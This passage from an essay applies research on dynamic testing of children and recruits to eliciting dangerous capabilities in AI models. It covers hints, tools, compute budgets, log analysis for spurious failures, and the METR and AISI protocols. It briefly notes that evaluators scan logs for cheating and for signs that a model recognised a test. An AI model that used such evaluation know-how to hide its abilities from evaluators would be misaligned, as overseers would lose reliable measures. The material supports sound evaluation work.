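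The study also had no group that only practised. In an earlier study, Embretson had found that practice without help produced about half the improvement that physical models did. Some of the "response to wooden models" is therefore probably a response to practice. She considered whether testers could give people more practice items and use the later score, which reflects both starting ability and response. She preferred to measure the two separately, because one kind of learning may depend more on starting ability and another more on response to help.

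### How help changed what the test measured

Embretson had built the items so that she could tell what made each one hard. They differed in how far the recruit had to rotate the pattern mentally and in how many surfaces had to move during folding. Recruits could solve six of the 24 items in each version without folding, by noticing where one marking was relative to the others. She then checked whether the same features accounted for errors and response times on all three tests.

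They did, but in different proportions. Items that required no folding became much easier relative to the rest, and the weight of this distinction in her model of item difficulty rose from 0.10 on the first test to 0.48 on the second and 0.64 on the third. The recruits had apparently learned when they could skip the folding. On the first test, items with one moving surface were far easier than those with two or three, probably because recruits could solve them by comparing neighbouring markings. This gap narrowed after help, which suggests that recruits were folding more consistently.

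Embretson concluded that the later scores improved the prediction because help had made the recruits' methods more stable and better suited to each kind of item. An unfamiliar test partly measures how well someone improvises a method, so giving everyone some help first makes it a better measure of the ability it was designed to test.

Cronbach and Furby noted this difficulty in 1970. They discussed experiments on physical coordination in which early scores depended on understanding the task and later scores depended on motor skill. Bright people understood the task quickly and then had no more to gain from understanding it, while others were still working it out. Two people could therefore make the same gain at the same stage for different reasons.

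Embretson's finding also does not quite fit her own model, which gives each item the same difficulty with and without help. Help made some items easier by more than others. A recruit's measured response to help is therefore an average over the items in this test, and a test with more items that required no folding would probably have shown a larger response.

### What carries over to AI models

*A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) argues that psychological tests and AI benchmarks pose the same basic problem, since both involve inferring an ability from right and wrong answers, and the ability may change during measurement. The paper leaves out safety evaluation because the right response there often depends on context and values. That reason applies less to many dangerous-capability tasks, which have clear outcomes, such as whether an attack on a computer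 works. Still, what follows is an inference from research on people.

Random error is much easier to reduce when testing models than when testing people. A person who has solved a puzzle once cannot attempt it as if it were new, which is why Embretson needed three versions of her test. A model with fixed weights and no memory between runs can attempt the same task hundreds of times, with and without help, without learning from earlier attempts. If it succeeds about half the time, 100 runs in each condition measure the gain with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and 2,500 runs in each reduce this to 1.4. The evaluator can also try cues alone, instruction alone, both, or neither, which removes the problem of order that Embretson faced. However, more runs do not compensate for having few tasks or remove any systematic effect of wording or settings.

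Evaluators can still recreate Bereiter's false link between low scores and large gains. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks. It will fail about 70 of them on a single attempt. If the evaluator then gives hints on those 70 and counts the successes, the count will include about 21 tasks that the model would have solved on a second attempt without hints. To correct for this, evaluators can also rerun the failed tasks without help.

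For models, as for people, the meaning of a gain depends on the starting level, and rerunning the test doesn't change that. If a hint takes one model from 2% to 8% and another from 50% to 82%, their gains are about equal in log-odds but very different in percentage points. The percentages are needed to estimate how often an assisted attack would succeed. But a small gain near zero can matter a lot if an attacker can keep trying. Over 30 independent attempts, a 2% success rate gives a 45% chance of at least one success, while an 8% rate gives a 92% chance.

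Scores of exactly zero are a harder problem. Embretson had to leave 78 recruits out of her ability estimates because they had scored 0% or 100% on at least one test, and the log-odds of those scores are infinite. That was a minor loss in her study, but in a dangerous-capability evaluation a zero is often the result evaluators need to explain. They can still put a lower limit on the response to help. If a model fails all 100 unaided runs of a task, its true success rate is probably below about 3%. If it then succeeds half the time with a hint, its response to the hint is probably at least about 3.5 in log-odds, and could be far larger.

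Help can also change what a task measures. To attack a program, a model may have to find a flaw and then write code that exploits it. A hint that names the faulty function removes most of the search, so the score without the hint reflects both skills, while the score with it mainly reflects the ability to write the exploit. The difference between the scores doesn't measure either skill. An evaluator could check for this as Embretson did, by varying the tasks. If models fail more often on larger programs without the hint but not with it, the hint has probably replaced the search. In that case Cronbach and Furby's advice applies, and the evaluator should report the two scores separately, along with the exact hint.

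## How well assisted scores predict later achievement in people

A dynamic test takes longer than a static one, so a tester needs a reason to use it. If she wants to predict how a child will do later, the dynamic score has to improve on the prediction she could make from static scores alone. The dynamic scores of Embretson's recruits met this standard, called incremental validity, but the recruits were adults learning about logic gates. Most of the other evidence comes from children learning to read.

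Researchers usually check for incremental validity with regression. They predict the later outcome from the static scores, add the dynamic score, and record how much more of the variation in the outcome they can explain. With one test of each kind, the increase is

added variance = (r_D − r_S × r_SD)² / (1 − r_SD²)

where r_D is the correlation between the dynamic score and the outcome, r_S the correlation between the static score and the outcome, and r_SD the correlation between the two tests.

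A dynamic test, which gives help, can predict later reading as well as an unaided test and still add almost nothing to the unaided test's prediction. Suppose each test correlates with later reading at 0.5. If the two tests correlate with each other at 0.9, adding the dynamic test raises the variation explained by about 1 percentage point. The gain is about 6 points if they correlate at 0.6, and about 13 points if they correlate at 0.3.

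Even 6% improves the prediction for an individual child only slightly. On a reading test with a standard deviation of 15 points, a prediction from the static score alone would have a typical error of about 13.0 points. Adding the dynamic score would reduce that to about 12.4.

### The early reviews

In 1998 Elena Grigorenko and Robert Sternberg reviewed the main approaches to dynamic testing. They criticised the field for vague concepts, slow procedures and doubtful psychometrics, especially in its use of gain scores, according to Dixon, Oxley and Nash in *Does Dynamic Assessment Offer An Alternative Approach to Identifying Reading Disorder?* (2022).

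Three years later, Lee Swanson and Catherine Lussier pooled 170 effect sizes from 30 experimental studies. They mainly studied how much dynamic procedures raise scores, which is a separate question from prediction. If every child gained the same amount, even a large gain would not help a tester predict which children will do better later.

In 2008, Caffrey, Fuchs and Fuchs reviewed 24 studies of how well static and dynamic scores predict later achievement. The two kinds of score had similar correlations with achievement. But when researchers put both into a regression, the dynamic scores explained some variation that the static scores did not, in subjects including mathematics, reading and writing. The formula above shows how both results can hold, provided the two kinds of test overlap only in part.

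Caffrey and colleagues also found that dynamic scores predicted better when the feedback was non-contingent, meaning that the examiner gave the same help whatever the child answered. *Characteristics of dynamic assessments of word reading skills and their implications* (Wood, Biggs and Molnar, 2023) reports this finding correctly in its introduction but reverses it in its discussion.

The slip is understandable because graduated prompts fit both descriptions. The hints are fixed, but a child gets them only after a wrong answer. The finding is therefore some evidence that scores with standardised help predict later achievement better than scores with help an examiner tailors to the child, but it doesn't establish how well graduated prompts predict it.

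### Growth in reading

Dixon's group has published two reviews of dynamic tests in reading. One covers 18 studies of children's later reading ability or their improvement in reading. In each study, researchers added a dynamic score to an analysis that already included static measures. Wood and colleagues report that the dynamic score explained an additional 1 to 21% of the variation in later word reading when the test measured phonological awareness (the ability to notice and manipulate the sounds in spoken words) or decoding (the ability to turn written letters into words). Across the whole review, the median additional variation explained was about 5%.

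The improvement depends heavily on which static measures researchers include. Hamavandi and colleagues gave Iranian teenagers a dynamic test of how English words are built from parts, such as "beastly" from "beast". The test explained a further 33% of the variation in reading comprehension, but the only static measure they controlled for was a test of the same skill. Fuchs and colleagues controlled for vocabulary, IQ, attention, reading fluency and several other measures, and their dynamic decoding test explained a further 1% of the variation in reading comprehension.

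In a Chilean study, dynamic scores added 4 to 5% to the prediction of reading comprehension after the researchers controlled for earlier comprehension, but this gain was no longer significant once they also controlled for non-verbal reasoning. In a second Chilean study, a combined score from three dynamic tests still improved the prediction after both controls. Even so, a claim that a dynamic test "adds 20%" is hard to interpret without knowing which other measures were already included in the prediction. Some of what looks like response to help may be general reasoning ability, which a static test can also measure.

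### Finding children with a reading disorder

The other review, by Dixon and colleagues, covers 15 studies that used dynamic tests to identify children who had a reading disorder or would later develop one. Many of these studies report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen child with the disorder gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen child without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

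Bridges and Catts tested one sample of kindergarten children on removing a sound from a word. The static test had an AUC of 0.61, and the dynamic version had an AUC of 0.69. Dynamic tests of decoding generally did better, with AUCs of 0.8 or above either alone or with other measures. Combining static and dynamic scores gave slightly better results than dynamic scores alone, so Dixon and colleagues do not recommend dropping the static tests.

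Compton and colleagues compared a dynamic test with tracking children's progress over five weeks. Adding one dynamic decoding test to their battery of static tests made it significantly more accurate, with an AUC of 0.953. Adding the five-week progress measures instead also made it more accurate. A single dynamic session may therefore provide some of the same information as several weeks of observation.

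The choice of score can matter more than whether a test is dynamic. O'Connor and Jenkins taught children to split words into their first sound and the rest. Replacing the static total score with the dynamic total score barely improved their predictions. When they used the number of attempts each child needed to master the task, they wrongly flagged 9 children instead of 26.

### A pooled correlation of 0.49

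The largest synthesis, *Dynamic assessments of word reading skills* (Wood, Biggs and Molnar, 2024), pooled 192 effect sizes from 35 studies of children aged four to ten. It gives the overall result as "g = 0.49". This figure is a correlation, although g normally stands for Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations. In the companion paper, which uses the same data, Wood and colleagues explain that they transformed the correlations, averaged them and converted the average back into a correlation. They report it there as r = 0.49, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.55.

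Whether 0.49 is a correlation or a Hedges' g makes a considerable difference. A correlation of 0.49 means that dynamic scores account for about 24% of the variation in word reading. A Hedges' g of 0.49, for two groups of equal size, would correspond to a correlation of only about 0.24, or about 6% of the variation.

The pooled figure measures how closely dynamic scores and reading are related, so it doesn't show how much dynamic scores add to static scores in predicting reading. Only 116 of the 192 effect sizes test prediction, by relating a dynamic score to later reading. The other 76 relate it to reading at about the same time.

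Static tests correlate with reading about as strongly as assisted tests do. Wood and colleagues cite two earlier reviews of static tests for each skill, and the table shows the results of those reviews next to Wood and colleagues' own.

| Skill | Static tests and later reading | Dynamic tests and reading |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | 0.53 and 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Phonological awareness | 0.42 and 0.43 | 0.47 |
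| Matching letters or symbols to sounds | 0.50 and 0.52 | 0.32 |

Dynamic and conventional tests of the first two skills predict reading about equally well, as Caffrey and colleagues had found. Dynamic tests do worse on matching symbols to sounds. Wood and colleagues suggest that this task is too simple to show much about how children learn. Another possible reason is that the letters a five-year-old knows reflect years of stories and alphabet games at home, which continue to help her at school. A dynamic test with invented symbols deliberately excludes that experience, so it measures learning more fairly but may predict reading less well.

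The results also vary widely around the average. About 92% of the variation among the effect sizes reflects real differences between results rather than sampling error, and most of it lies between groups of studies. In one study of 71 children, correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.39 depending on the task and the reading measure. Another study found correlations of 0.44 and 0.87, but it had only nine children, and with a sample that small, a correlation of 0.44 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.85.

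### Graduated prompts and test-teach-retest

Wood and colleagues found that scores on tests with graduated prompts had a correlation of 0.54 with reading, compared with 0.36 for tests that teach the child and then retest her. They report the difference as highly significant, but the confidence intervals overlap (0.49 to 0.59 for prompts and 0.19 to 0.56 for teaching), so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

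They think teaching may predict less well because examiners teach in different ways, while prompts follow a script. Another explanation is that the two formats produce different kinds of score. A child who can already do a task needs no prompts, so a count of prompts partly measures starting ability. A gain score subtracts starting ability and can also be unreliable, as Cronbach and Furby warned. Prompt counts might therefore correlate more strongly with reading partly because they resemble static scores. If so, their advantage would shrink once researchers controlled for a static test.

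The studies of each format also differ in the skills, age groups and reading measures that researchers chose, and Dixon and colleagues saw no clear difference between the formats in how accurately they identified reading disorder. To find out which format is better, researchers would have to give the same children both kinds of test on the same skill and compare what each adds to a static score.

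### Calculation and word problems in first grade

In 2012, Pamela Seethaler and colleagues published one of the more informative studies of a subject other than reading. Near the start of first grade, they gave 184 children a dynamic test of mathematics the children had not yet learned. The score was the amount of help a child needed to learn it. The children also took static tests of mathematics, language and reasoning, including one on comparing quantities. Near the end of the year, the researchers tested the children on calculation and word problems.

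For calculation, the best single predictor was the static test of comparing quantities, which accounted for about 9% of the variation that all the measures together explained. The dynamic test came third. For word problems, the dynamic test was the best predictor, at about 12% of the explained variation. If the measures together explained half of the total variation, for example, that 12% would be 6% of the total, which is close to the median in the reading studies.

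Seethaler and colleagues take the contrast to mean that calculation and word problems draw on different abilities, which seems right. A six-year-old who is good at sums has mostly practised them, whereas a word problem gives her a situation to work out. Learning unfamiliar mathematics with help seems closer to the second task. The same dynamic score can therefore be the best predictor of one outcome and only a moderate predictor of another, even within the same school subject.

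### A prediction that faded

In *Does a dynamic test of phonological awareness predict early reading difficulties?*, Gellert and Elbro (2017) followed 160 children in Denmark from the autumn of kindergarten to the end of first grade. The children, who were about six, first took a static test in which they had to identify sounds in words. The researchers then returned to the items each child had got wrong and counted the graduated prompts the child needed.

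Earlier studies had used static tests that were too hard for many of the children. When most children score near zero, a test cannot separate those who will soon catch up from those who won't, and almost any other measure will look useful by comparison. Gellert and Elbro avoided this problem, called a floor effect, by choosing easier static tests of letter knowledge and phonological awareness.

At the end of kindergarten, the dynamic score added 7% to the variation in word reading that the static tests explained. By November of first grade it added 3%, and at the end of first grade, about a year after the first follow-up, it no longer made a significant difference. The downward trend is clear enough, but a study of 160 children could easily miss an improvement of 1%, so the final result doesn't establish that the dynamic score had stopped adding anything.

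The same researchers got a more lasting result with a different task. In *Try a little bit of teaching* (2017), Gellert and Elbro taught 171 kindergarten children three invented letters and how to blend their sounds into words, then tested them on new words made from the same letters. The scores did improve the prediction of reading difficulties at the end of first grade, even after the researchers controlled for several static measures, including early word reading and non-verbal IQ. Learning to blend letters into words is much like learning to read, while their other task, identifying sounds, covers only one of the skills that reading requires.

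The timing of the test also affects how much it adds to prediction. In a later study, Gellert and Elbro gave 158 children one version of the dynamic decoding test before formal reading lessons began and a parallel version a few months into first grade. According to Dixon and colleagues, the earlier test added 3 to 5% to the prediction of difficulties in reading accuracy at the end of second grade, while the later one added 1 to 3%. By the later test, all the children had had some teaching, so an ordinary test of reading or letter knowledge partly measured how well they had responded to it, which left the dynamic test with less to add.

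### When help adds to the prediction

Floor effects probably account for some of the advantage of dynamic tests in kindergarten. In those cases, writing easier static items is a simpler solution. Gellert and Elbro's 7% is valuable because they had already used easier static items and the dynamic score still helped. The findings on age are consistent with those on timing. Wood and colleagues found that dynamic scores correlated less strongly with reading at ages eight and nine than at four to seven. By then, most children have had several years of lessons, so they know enough for static tests to measure.

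Unequal opportunity to learn is a better reason to use a dynamic test, because easier items do not remove it. A child who has heard little English may fail an easy English test for the same reason she fails a hard one. The clearest evidence comes from Petersen and colleagues, who taught American kindergarten children to read four nonsense words and followed them for years. A static test identified about half of all the children who later had a reading disorder, but only about a third of the Hispanic children who did, most of whom were still learning English. The dynamic test identified 69 to 92% of the affected children in the whole sample and 87 to 100% of those in the Hispanic group. (A test that flagged every child would also reach 100%, so high figures like these are impressive only if the test raises few false alarms.)

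The long-term results for the two groups went in opposite directions. Among White children, the additional variation explained by the dynamic test fell from 7% in second grade to 2% in fifth grade. Among Hispanic children it rose from 5% to 14%, so the test's added predictive value does not always fade. One possible explanation is that the Hispanic children's early static scores mostly reflected how much English they knew, and that their ability to learn became more important as their English improved. Petersen and colleagues followed only one cohort, so the finding needs to be replicated in others.

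Their result can be consistent with Wood and colleagues' finding that dynamic scores correlate with reading about equally well in bilingual and monolingual children. A dynamic test that is equally accurate in both groups can still be more useful in one of them if static tests are less accurate for that group. Wood and colleagues also note that few studies have tested bilingual children, even though helping such children is one of the main arguments for the method.

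A dynamic test can still underestimate a child's ability if the child cannot understand the help. The National Center on Improving Literacy's *Dynamic Assessment for Identifying English Learner’s Risk for Mathematics Disabilities* describes a mathematics test with increasingly guided instruction, which researchers gave in both English and Spanish. For children who mainly spoke Spanish, the Spanish version gave a fairer picture of their ability and better predicted their later calculation. A Spanish-speaking child who gains nothing from hints in English might therefore benefit from the same hints in Spanish.

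Assisted scores add least to a prediction when the assisted task has little in common with the outcome. Swanson gave ten-year-olds a long battery of working memory tests with hints to try to identify those with reading disorder. In one of his studies, the scores correctly classified at most about 15% of the children who had the disorder. In another, only one dynamic score improved the prediction, and it explained 5% of the variation. A very small amount of help may also add little. Gruhn and colleagues gave children a single hint after each wrong answer on a reading comprehension test. The children's first answers predicted how much their comprehension would grow over the school year, but their second answers did not.

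These patterns rest on fairly thin evidence. The median study of reading growth had 120 participants, and the median study of reading disorder had 158. Researchers tend to design their own tests, so exact replications are rare. Three of the studies of reading disorder used the same decoding test, but all three came from Petersen's group and two followed the same children. Small studies with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished. A plot of the effect sizes in Wood and colleagues' analysis looks somewhat lopsided, as it would if such studies were missing, but a statistical test for this was not significant.

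### The Olivia argument

Elliott, Resing and Beckmann raise a more basic objection to judging dynamic tests by what they predict. They use the example of a child called Olivia, who shows her potential when someone helps her. If her school doesn't continue that help, she will probably keep struggling, and her poor static score will have predicted her achievement better than the dynamic test did, even though the dynamic test may have been right about what she could do.

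This could explain why dynamic scores add so little on average. Suppose that a third of children later receive the kind of help they had in the test, and that response to help explains 36% of the variation in later achievement beyond starting ability among them, but none among the others. If all the children were analysed together, response to help would explain only about 4%, because the correlation of 0.6 among the children who got help would fall to about 0.2 in the whole group.

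But this argument lets defenders of dynamic assessment credit the test if Olivia does well and blame the school if she does badly. To make the claim testable, they have to say beforehand what help a child will receive later and predict her achievement under those conditions. An evaluator who gave hints to an AI model would likewise have to say what help the model's later users could provide.

Some researchers have come close to this by predicting how children respond to extra teaching. In 2014 Eunsoo Cho and colleagues studied first-graders who had made too little progress in ordinary reading lessons and then received 14 weeks of small-group tutoring. A dynamic decoding test explained 3 to 13% of the variation in how the children responded, beyond the other predictors, depending on which of those the researchers included. Aravena and colleagues found that a dynamic test also helped to predict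 the progress of children with dyslexia after a reading intervention. Caffrey and colleagues had likewise concluded that dynamic tests could help to identify children who would respond to instruction.

These results support Elliott and colleagues' view that a dynamic score is most informative about children who will get help. They do less to answer the objection that the predictions are small, since an additional 3 to 13% is not clearly more than dynamic tests add in ordinary classrooms. A proper test of the Olivia argument would give many children a dynamic test and then randomly assign them to tutoring or their usual lessons. If the argument is right, the dynamic score should predict achievement much better among the tutored children.

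## Help that adds no knowledge of the task: repairs, tools and computing time

Carlson and Wiedl found that children lost fewer marks to impulsiveness on Raven's puzzles when the examiner changed the test conditions. An evaluator can do something similar for an AI model by repairing a faulty test, rewording the instructions, or providing tools and more computing time. These changes give the model no information about the solution, so if it then succeeds, it has found the solution itself.

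Evaluators already give models all of this help, but they usually treat it as preparation for a test and often report only the final score. The idea of treating each kind of help as a separate level, and scoring the model before and after it, is an inference from dynamic assessment.

It can be hard to tell this kind of help from a hint. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, suggested a rule in guidelines from 2024. A fact, such as today's date or how the tools work, counts as general help if evaluators could usefully put it in the prompt for every task. If the fact matters for only one task, METR treats the model's ignorance of it as a real limitation. By this rule, a reminder to check the answer is general help, while the name of the faulty function in a program is a hint.

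### What each kind of help rules out

Evaluators should first check that the test works. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, list several tests that did not. A scoring bug in one benchmark understated the performance of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and overly strict grading in another understated that of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Repairing a test rules out failures unrelated to the model's ability, including those where the model found the answer but wrote it in the wrong format.

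Clearer instructions rule out misunderstanding as a cause of failure, for example when a model interprets an ambiguous task reasonably but not as the grader expected. General strategy prompts, such as "think step by step", rule out a poor approach. They resemble the first prompt in Touw and colleagues' series, which only told the child to look again and think.

Giving a model the tools it needs for a task rules out the possibility that it fails only because it lacks them. For example, a model that cannot run code has to get a program right without testing it, which few human programmers could do reliably. Kirgis and colleagues report that adding missing tools often improves performance by more than 10%.

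A better scaffold rules out failures in the software around the model, such as losing track of earlier steps or giving the model conflicting instructions. The Naptime scaffold greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's performance, but more work on a scaffold doesn't guarantee a higher score. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's default scaffolds with Anthropic's and OpenAI's specialised coding products. The products did no better with the two models tested, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

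A longer time budget makes it less likely that a model failed because it ran out of time, and repeated attempts make it less likely that it failed through bad luck. A model that solves a task 20% of the time has only about an 11% chance of failing all of ten independent attempts.

Testing every combination of these seven kinds of help would take 128 conditions. If evaluators only need to know whether a model can do something dangerous, they can start with all seven and, if it succeeds, remove them one at a time. But some help can make a model fail. For example, a prompt that tells it to check every step may make it run out of budget. Evaluators should therefore try a few different combinations before they conclude that the model can't do the task.

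### Finding spurious failures in the records

To find out why a model failed, evaluators read the log of the run, which records what the model received, what it wrote and what it did with its tools. METR's 2024 guidelines sort failures into three kinds. A failure is spurious if a small fix would remove it on nearly any task. Examples are crashes, refusals and prompts that accidentally cut off the instructions. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a technical concept. It is a trade-off if the fix for one task might cause problems on others.

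Evaluators first work on a set of practice tasks, where they fix the main causes of failure. They stop when they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. They then run the model on separate test tasks. If a failure is spurious, they fix the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. They do not fix real failures. An outside reviewer can check their decisions by reading the logs of the failed runs.

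Counting a spurious failure as a success can overstate a model's ability, since a run that crashed halfway might have failed later anyway. Rerunning the task is better when practical. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Newer guidance keeps the separate sets of tasks and the reading of logs, but relies less on one evaluator's judgement. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. The guidance recommends using software to scan large numbers of logs for refusals, cheating and signs that the model has recognised a test, and having people check a sample of the results. It mostly leaves out agents (models that use tools over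 many steps) and refers their evaluators to other documents, including an example protocol from METR.

Kirgis and colleagues set out a fuller method for agents. Evaluators choose a question, such as whether a low score reflects low ability, and make sure the logs contain what they need to answer it. They write a rubric for labelling the logs and compare the resulting labels with those of human readers, preferably on logs they did not use to write the rubric. Then they check how often each label appears in successful and failed runs.

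A label that is common in failed runs doesn't necessarily identify the cause of failure. Tool errors, for example, may be more common in those runs because a struggling model uses its tools more often. Kirgis and colleagues therefore warn against causal claims without an experiment. One such experiment would be to repair the tool and rerun the same tasks, which would also measure how the model responds to the repair.

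The researchers tried their method on τ-Bench Airline, which tests whether an agent can deal with simulated airline customers while following company policy. They developed their rubric from tasks that almost every agent failed, especially those where the more capable agents did relatively worse. AI judges then read the logs without seeing the scores, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had an expected answer that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

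Kirgis and colleagues scored 13 models on the share of tasks they solved in all five attempts. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. If every task had equal weight, the models must have averaged about 1.6% on the faulty ones, so half the benchmark measured almost nothing about their ability. The search for faulty tasks began with those that most agents failed, so it may have missed some errors that raised scores.

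### The AI Security Institute's protocol

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a checklist for elicitation experiments, which its researchers use across several areas of risk. They start by establishing a baseline so that they can measure how much the elicitation adds. They also plan their analysis and run a small pilot study, which can reveal a broken tool or a badly formatted prompt before the full experiment.

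The researchers then try to improve the model's performance. Under the checklist, they should fix glaring failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They must also avoid data leakage, which occurs when information from the final test influences choices they make before it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives a version of this rule that refers to AISI's protocol. Evaluators explore the model's behaviour on two to five tasks, tune their prompts and settings on another 70 to 80% of the tasks, and save the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score, though these percentages are only a starting point.

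The final tasks have to be separate from the ones used to choose a prompt. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model has a 30% chance of solving each task whichever prompt it gets. The best of the 20 prompts will probably score about 42% by luck alone, but would score around 30% on fresh tasks. However, setting aside 20 to 30% of the 50 tasks for the final test provides only 10 to 15 tasks, which gives a standard error of 12 to 14 percentage points. Evaluators with few dangerous tasks therefore have to choose between a biased score and a very imprecise one, unless they can write more tasks.

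AISI's researchers report both what worked and what didn't, so that colleagues don't repeat their failures. Negative results are also useful in a safety case, because when evaluators claim that a model lacks an ability, the list of methods they tried is the best evidence of how hard they looked for it.

### Where the figure of 5 to 20 times comes from

AISI says research has found that elicitation can improve performance as much as training a model with five to twenty times more computing power. The source is probably Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which gives the same two numbers. They reviewed techniques for improving a finished model and expressed the benefit of each as a "compute-equivalent gain".

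In principle, researchers calculate a technique's compute-equivalent gain by first measuring the performance of a model trained with an amount of computing C. They then apply the technique and measure the performance again. Next, they estimate C′, the amount of training computing that a model without the technique would need to match the second score. The compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C.

Davidson and colleagues searched published results, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a small model with a technique beat a larger model without it. In one case, Toolformer, a model trained to use tools including a calculator and a search engine, outperformed GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train. The gain on those benchmarks was therefore equivalent to a more than 20-fold increase in training computing.

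Where they had no such pair, they sometimes assumed that scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of training computing. In one case, using 200 times as much training computing raised a mathematics score by 20 percentage points, and a technique for choosing among solutions raised it by 8. On that assumption, the technique improved the score as much as multiplying training computing by 200^(8/20), or about 8.

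This method gives very high figures when extra training barely helps. If 200 times more computing had raised the score by only 5 points, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as equal to about 4,800 times more computing. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and one of their estimates for mathematics came to 1,200,000 times. They have little confidence in individual estimates but think the estimates together give a fair idea of the typical benefit.

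AISI's "between five and twenty" is also a loose summary, because Davidson and colleagues found that most of the techniques were worth more than a 5-fold increase in training computing, and some more than a 20-fold increase. These figures could be too high, since the people who introduced a technique may have chosen benchmarks that suited it. Several of the techniques also involve fine-tuning or worked examples, which go beyond the help discussed here. Asking a model to think step by step matched more than a 9-fold increase on many benchmarks, but recent models often reason this way by default, so the prompt would probably add less now.

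### Score against spending

The effect of a larger budget is easier to measure directly. In a 2026 review of capability metrics, METR describes a model by a curve s(x), where s is the score and x is the amount spent on a task, measured in money, time or tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes).

An evaluator can summarise the curve by the score at a fixed budget, which most published results report. The alternatives are the score at the plateau, where further spending adds little, and the spending needed to reach a target score s̄, which METR writes as s⁻¹(s̄). These measures can rank the same models differently, as in this imaginary example.

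| Budget per task, in millions of tokens | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 36% | 27% |
| 4 | 40% | 34% |
| 8 | 42% | 41% |
| 16 | 42% | 48% |
| 32 | 42% | 55% |
| 64 | 42% | 62% |

The older model leads by 9 points at 2 million tokens and trails by 20 at 64 million. It reaches a score of 40% with 4 million tokens, while the newer model needs about 7 million. The newer model reaches 50% with about 20 million tokens, but the older one never does because it plateaus at 42%. The newer model doesn't plateau in this range, so an evaluator can conclude only that it can score at least 62%.

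A model given a large budget may not use all of it. The blogger joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, describes a benchmark that gives agents ten hours to improve another model. Some of the agents stopped after two to four hours on average. An evaluator who recorded these as ten-hour scores would plot them at the wrong point on a curve of score against time.

### What larger budgets added

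In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured these curves for six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave each model the same simple scaffold and let it submit up to 999 answers. When a run became too long for the model to read at once, they summarised the earlier part. The table shows how much the average score rose from the usual published budget (or the top of its range) to the largest budget they tried.

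| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Largest budget, in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

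The small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro partly reflect their large usual budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. HealthBench's usual budget, by contrast, is tiny, and increasing it more than 600-fold still made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little when feedback is weak or absent.

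McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's data on cyberattacks. These covered 71 short exercises, with budgets of up to 50 million tokens, and a simulated 32-step attack called The Last Ones, with budgets of up to 100 million. All ten models tested on the short exercises were still improving at the largest budget, as were three of the five tested on The Last Ones. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Folkerts and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*. Performance rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens, across several orders of magnitude, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points.

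A small budget also distorts comparisons between generations of models. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks they analysed, but used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Folkerts and colleagues thought the newer models had improved in both respects. If progress mostly comes from solving harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, a test with a small fixed budget will miss more of it each year.

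AISI found this effect when it estimated how long a cybersecurity task, measured in human working time, the best models could complete with an 80% success rate. The estimate was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the previous year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

### Repeated attempts and feedback

A model can use extra computing time to work longer on one attempt or to make more attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones at the same total cost, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the rate rose only from 63% to 65%, and the three newest models did worse with ten attempts, probably because each was too short for a hard problem.

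They also tested whether models benefit from knowing if an answer is right. In one condition, the model saw only "Your answer has been saved" after each submission. In the other, it learned whether the answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points with it. (The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could otherwise solve by elimination.)

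Feedback about correctness gives a little information about the task, so it falls between general help and a hint. Whether an evaluator should give it depends on what a real user would know. Someone trying to break into a computer finds out whether the attempt worked, so feedback is part of the normal conditions for that task, but someone following a model's instructions for a long laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks.

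For the scores without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues gave a model credit if any of its submissions was correct, even if it later replaced the right answer with a wrong one. When they counted only the first or last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The more generous score shows what the model can produce, but a user who cannot recognise the right answer would get less from the model.

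### When the curve is still rising

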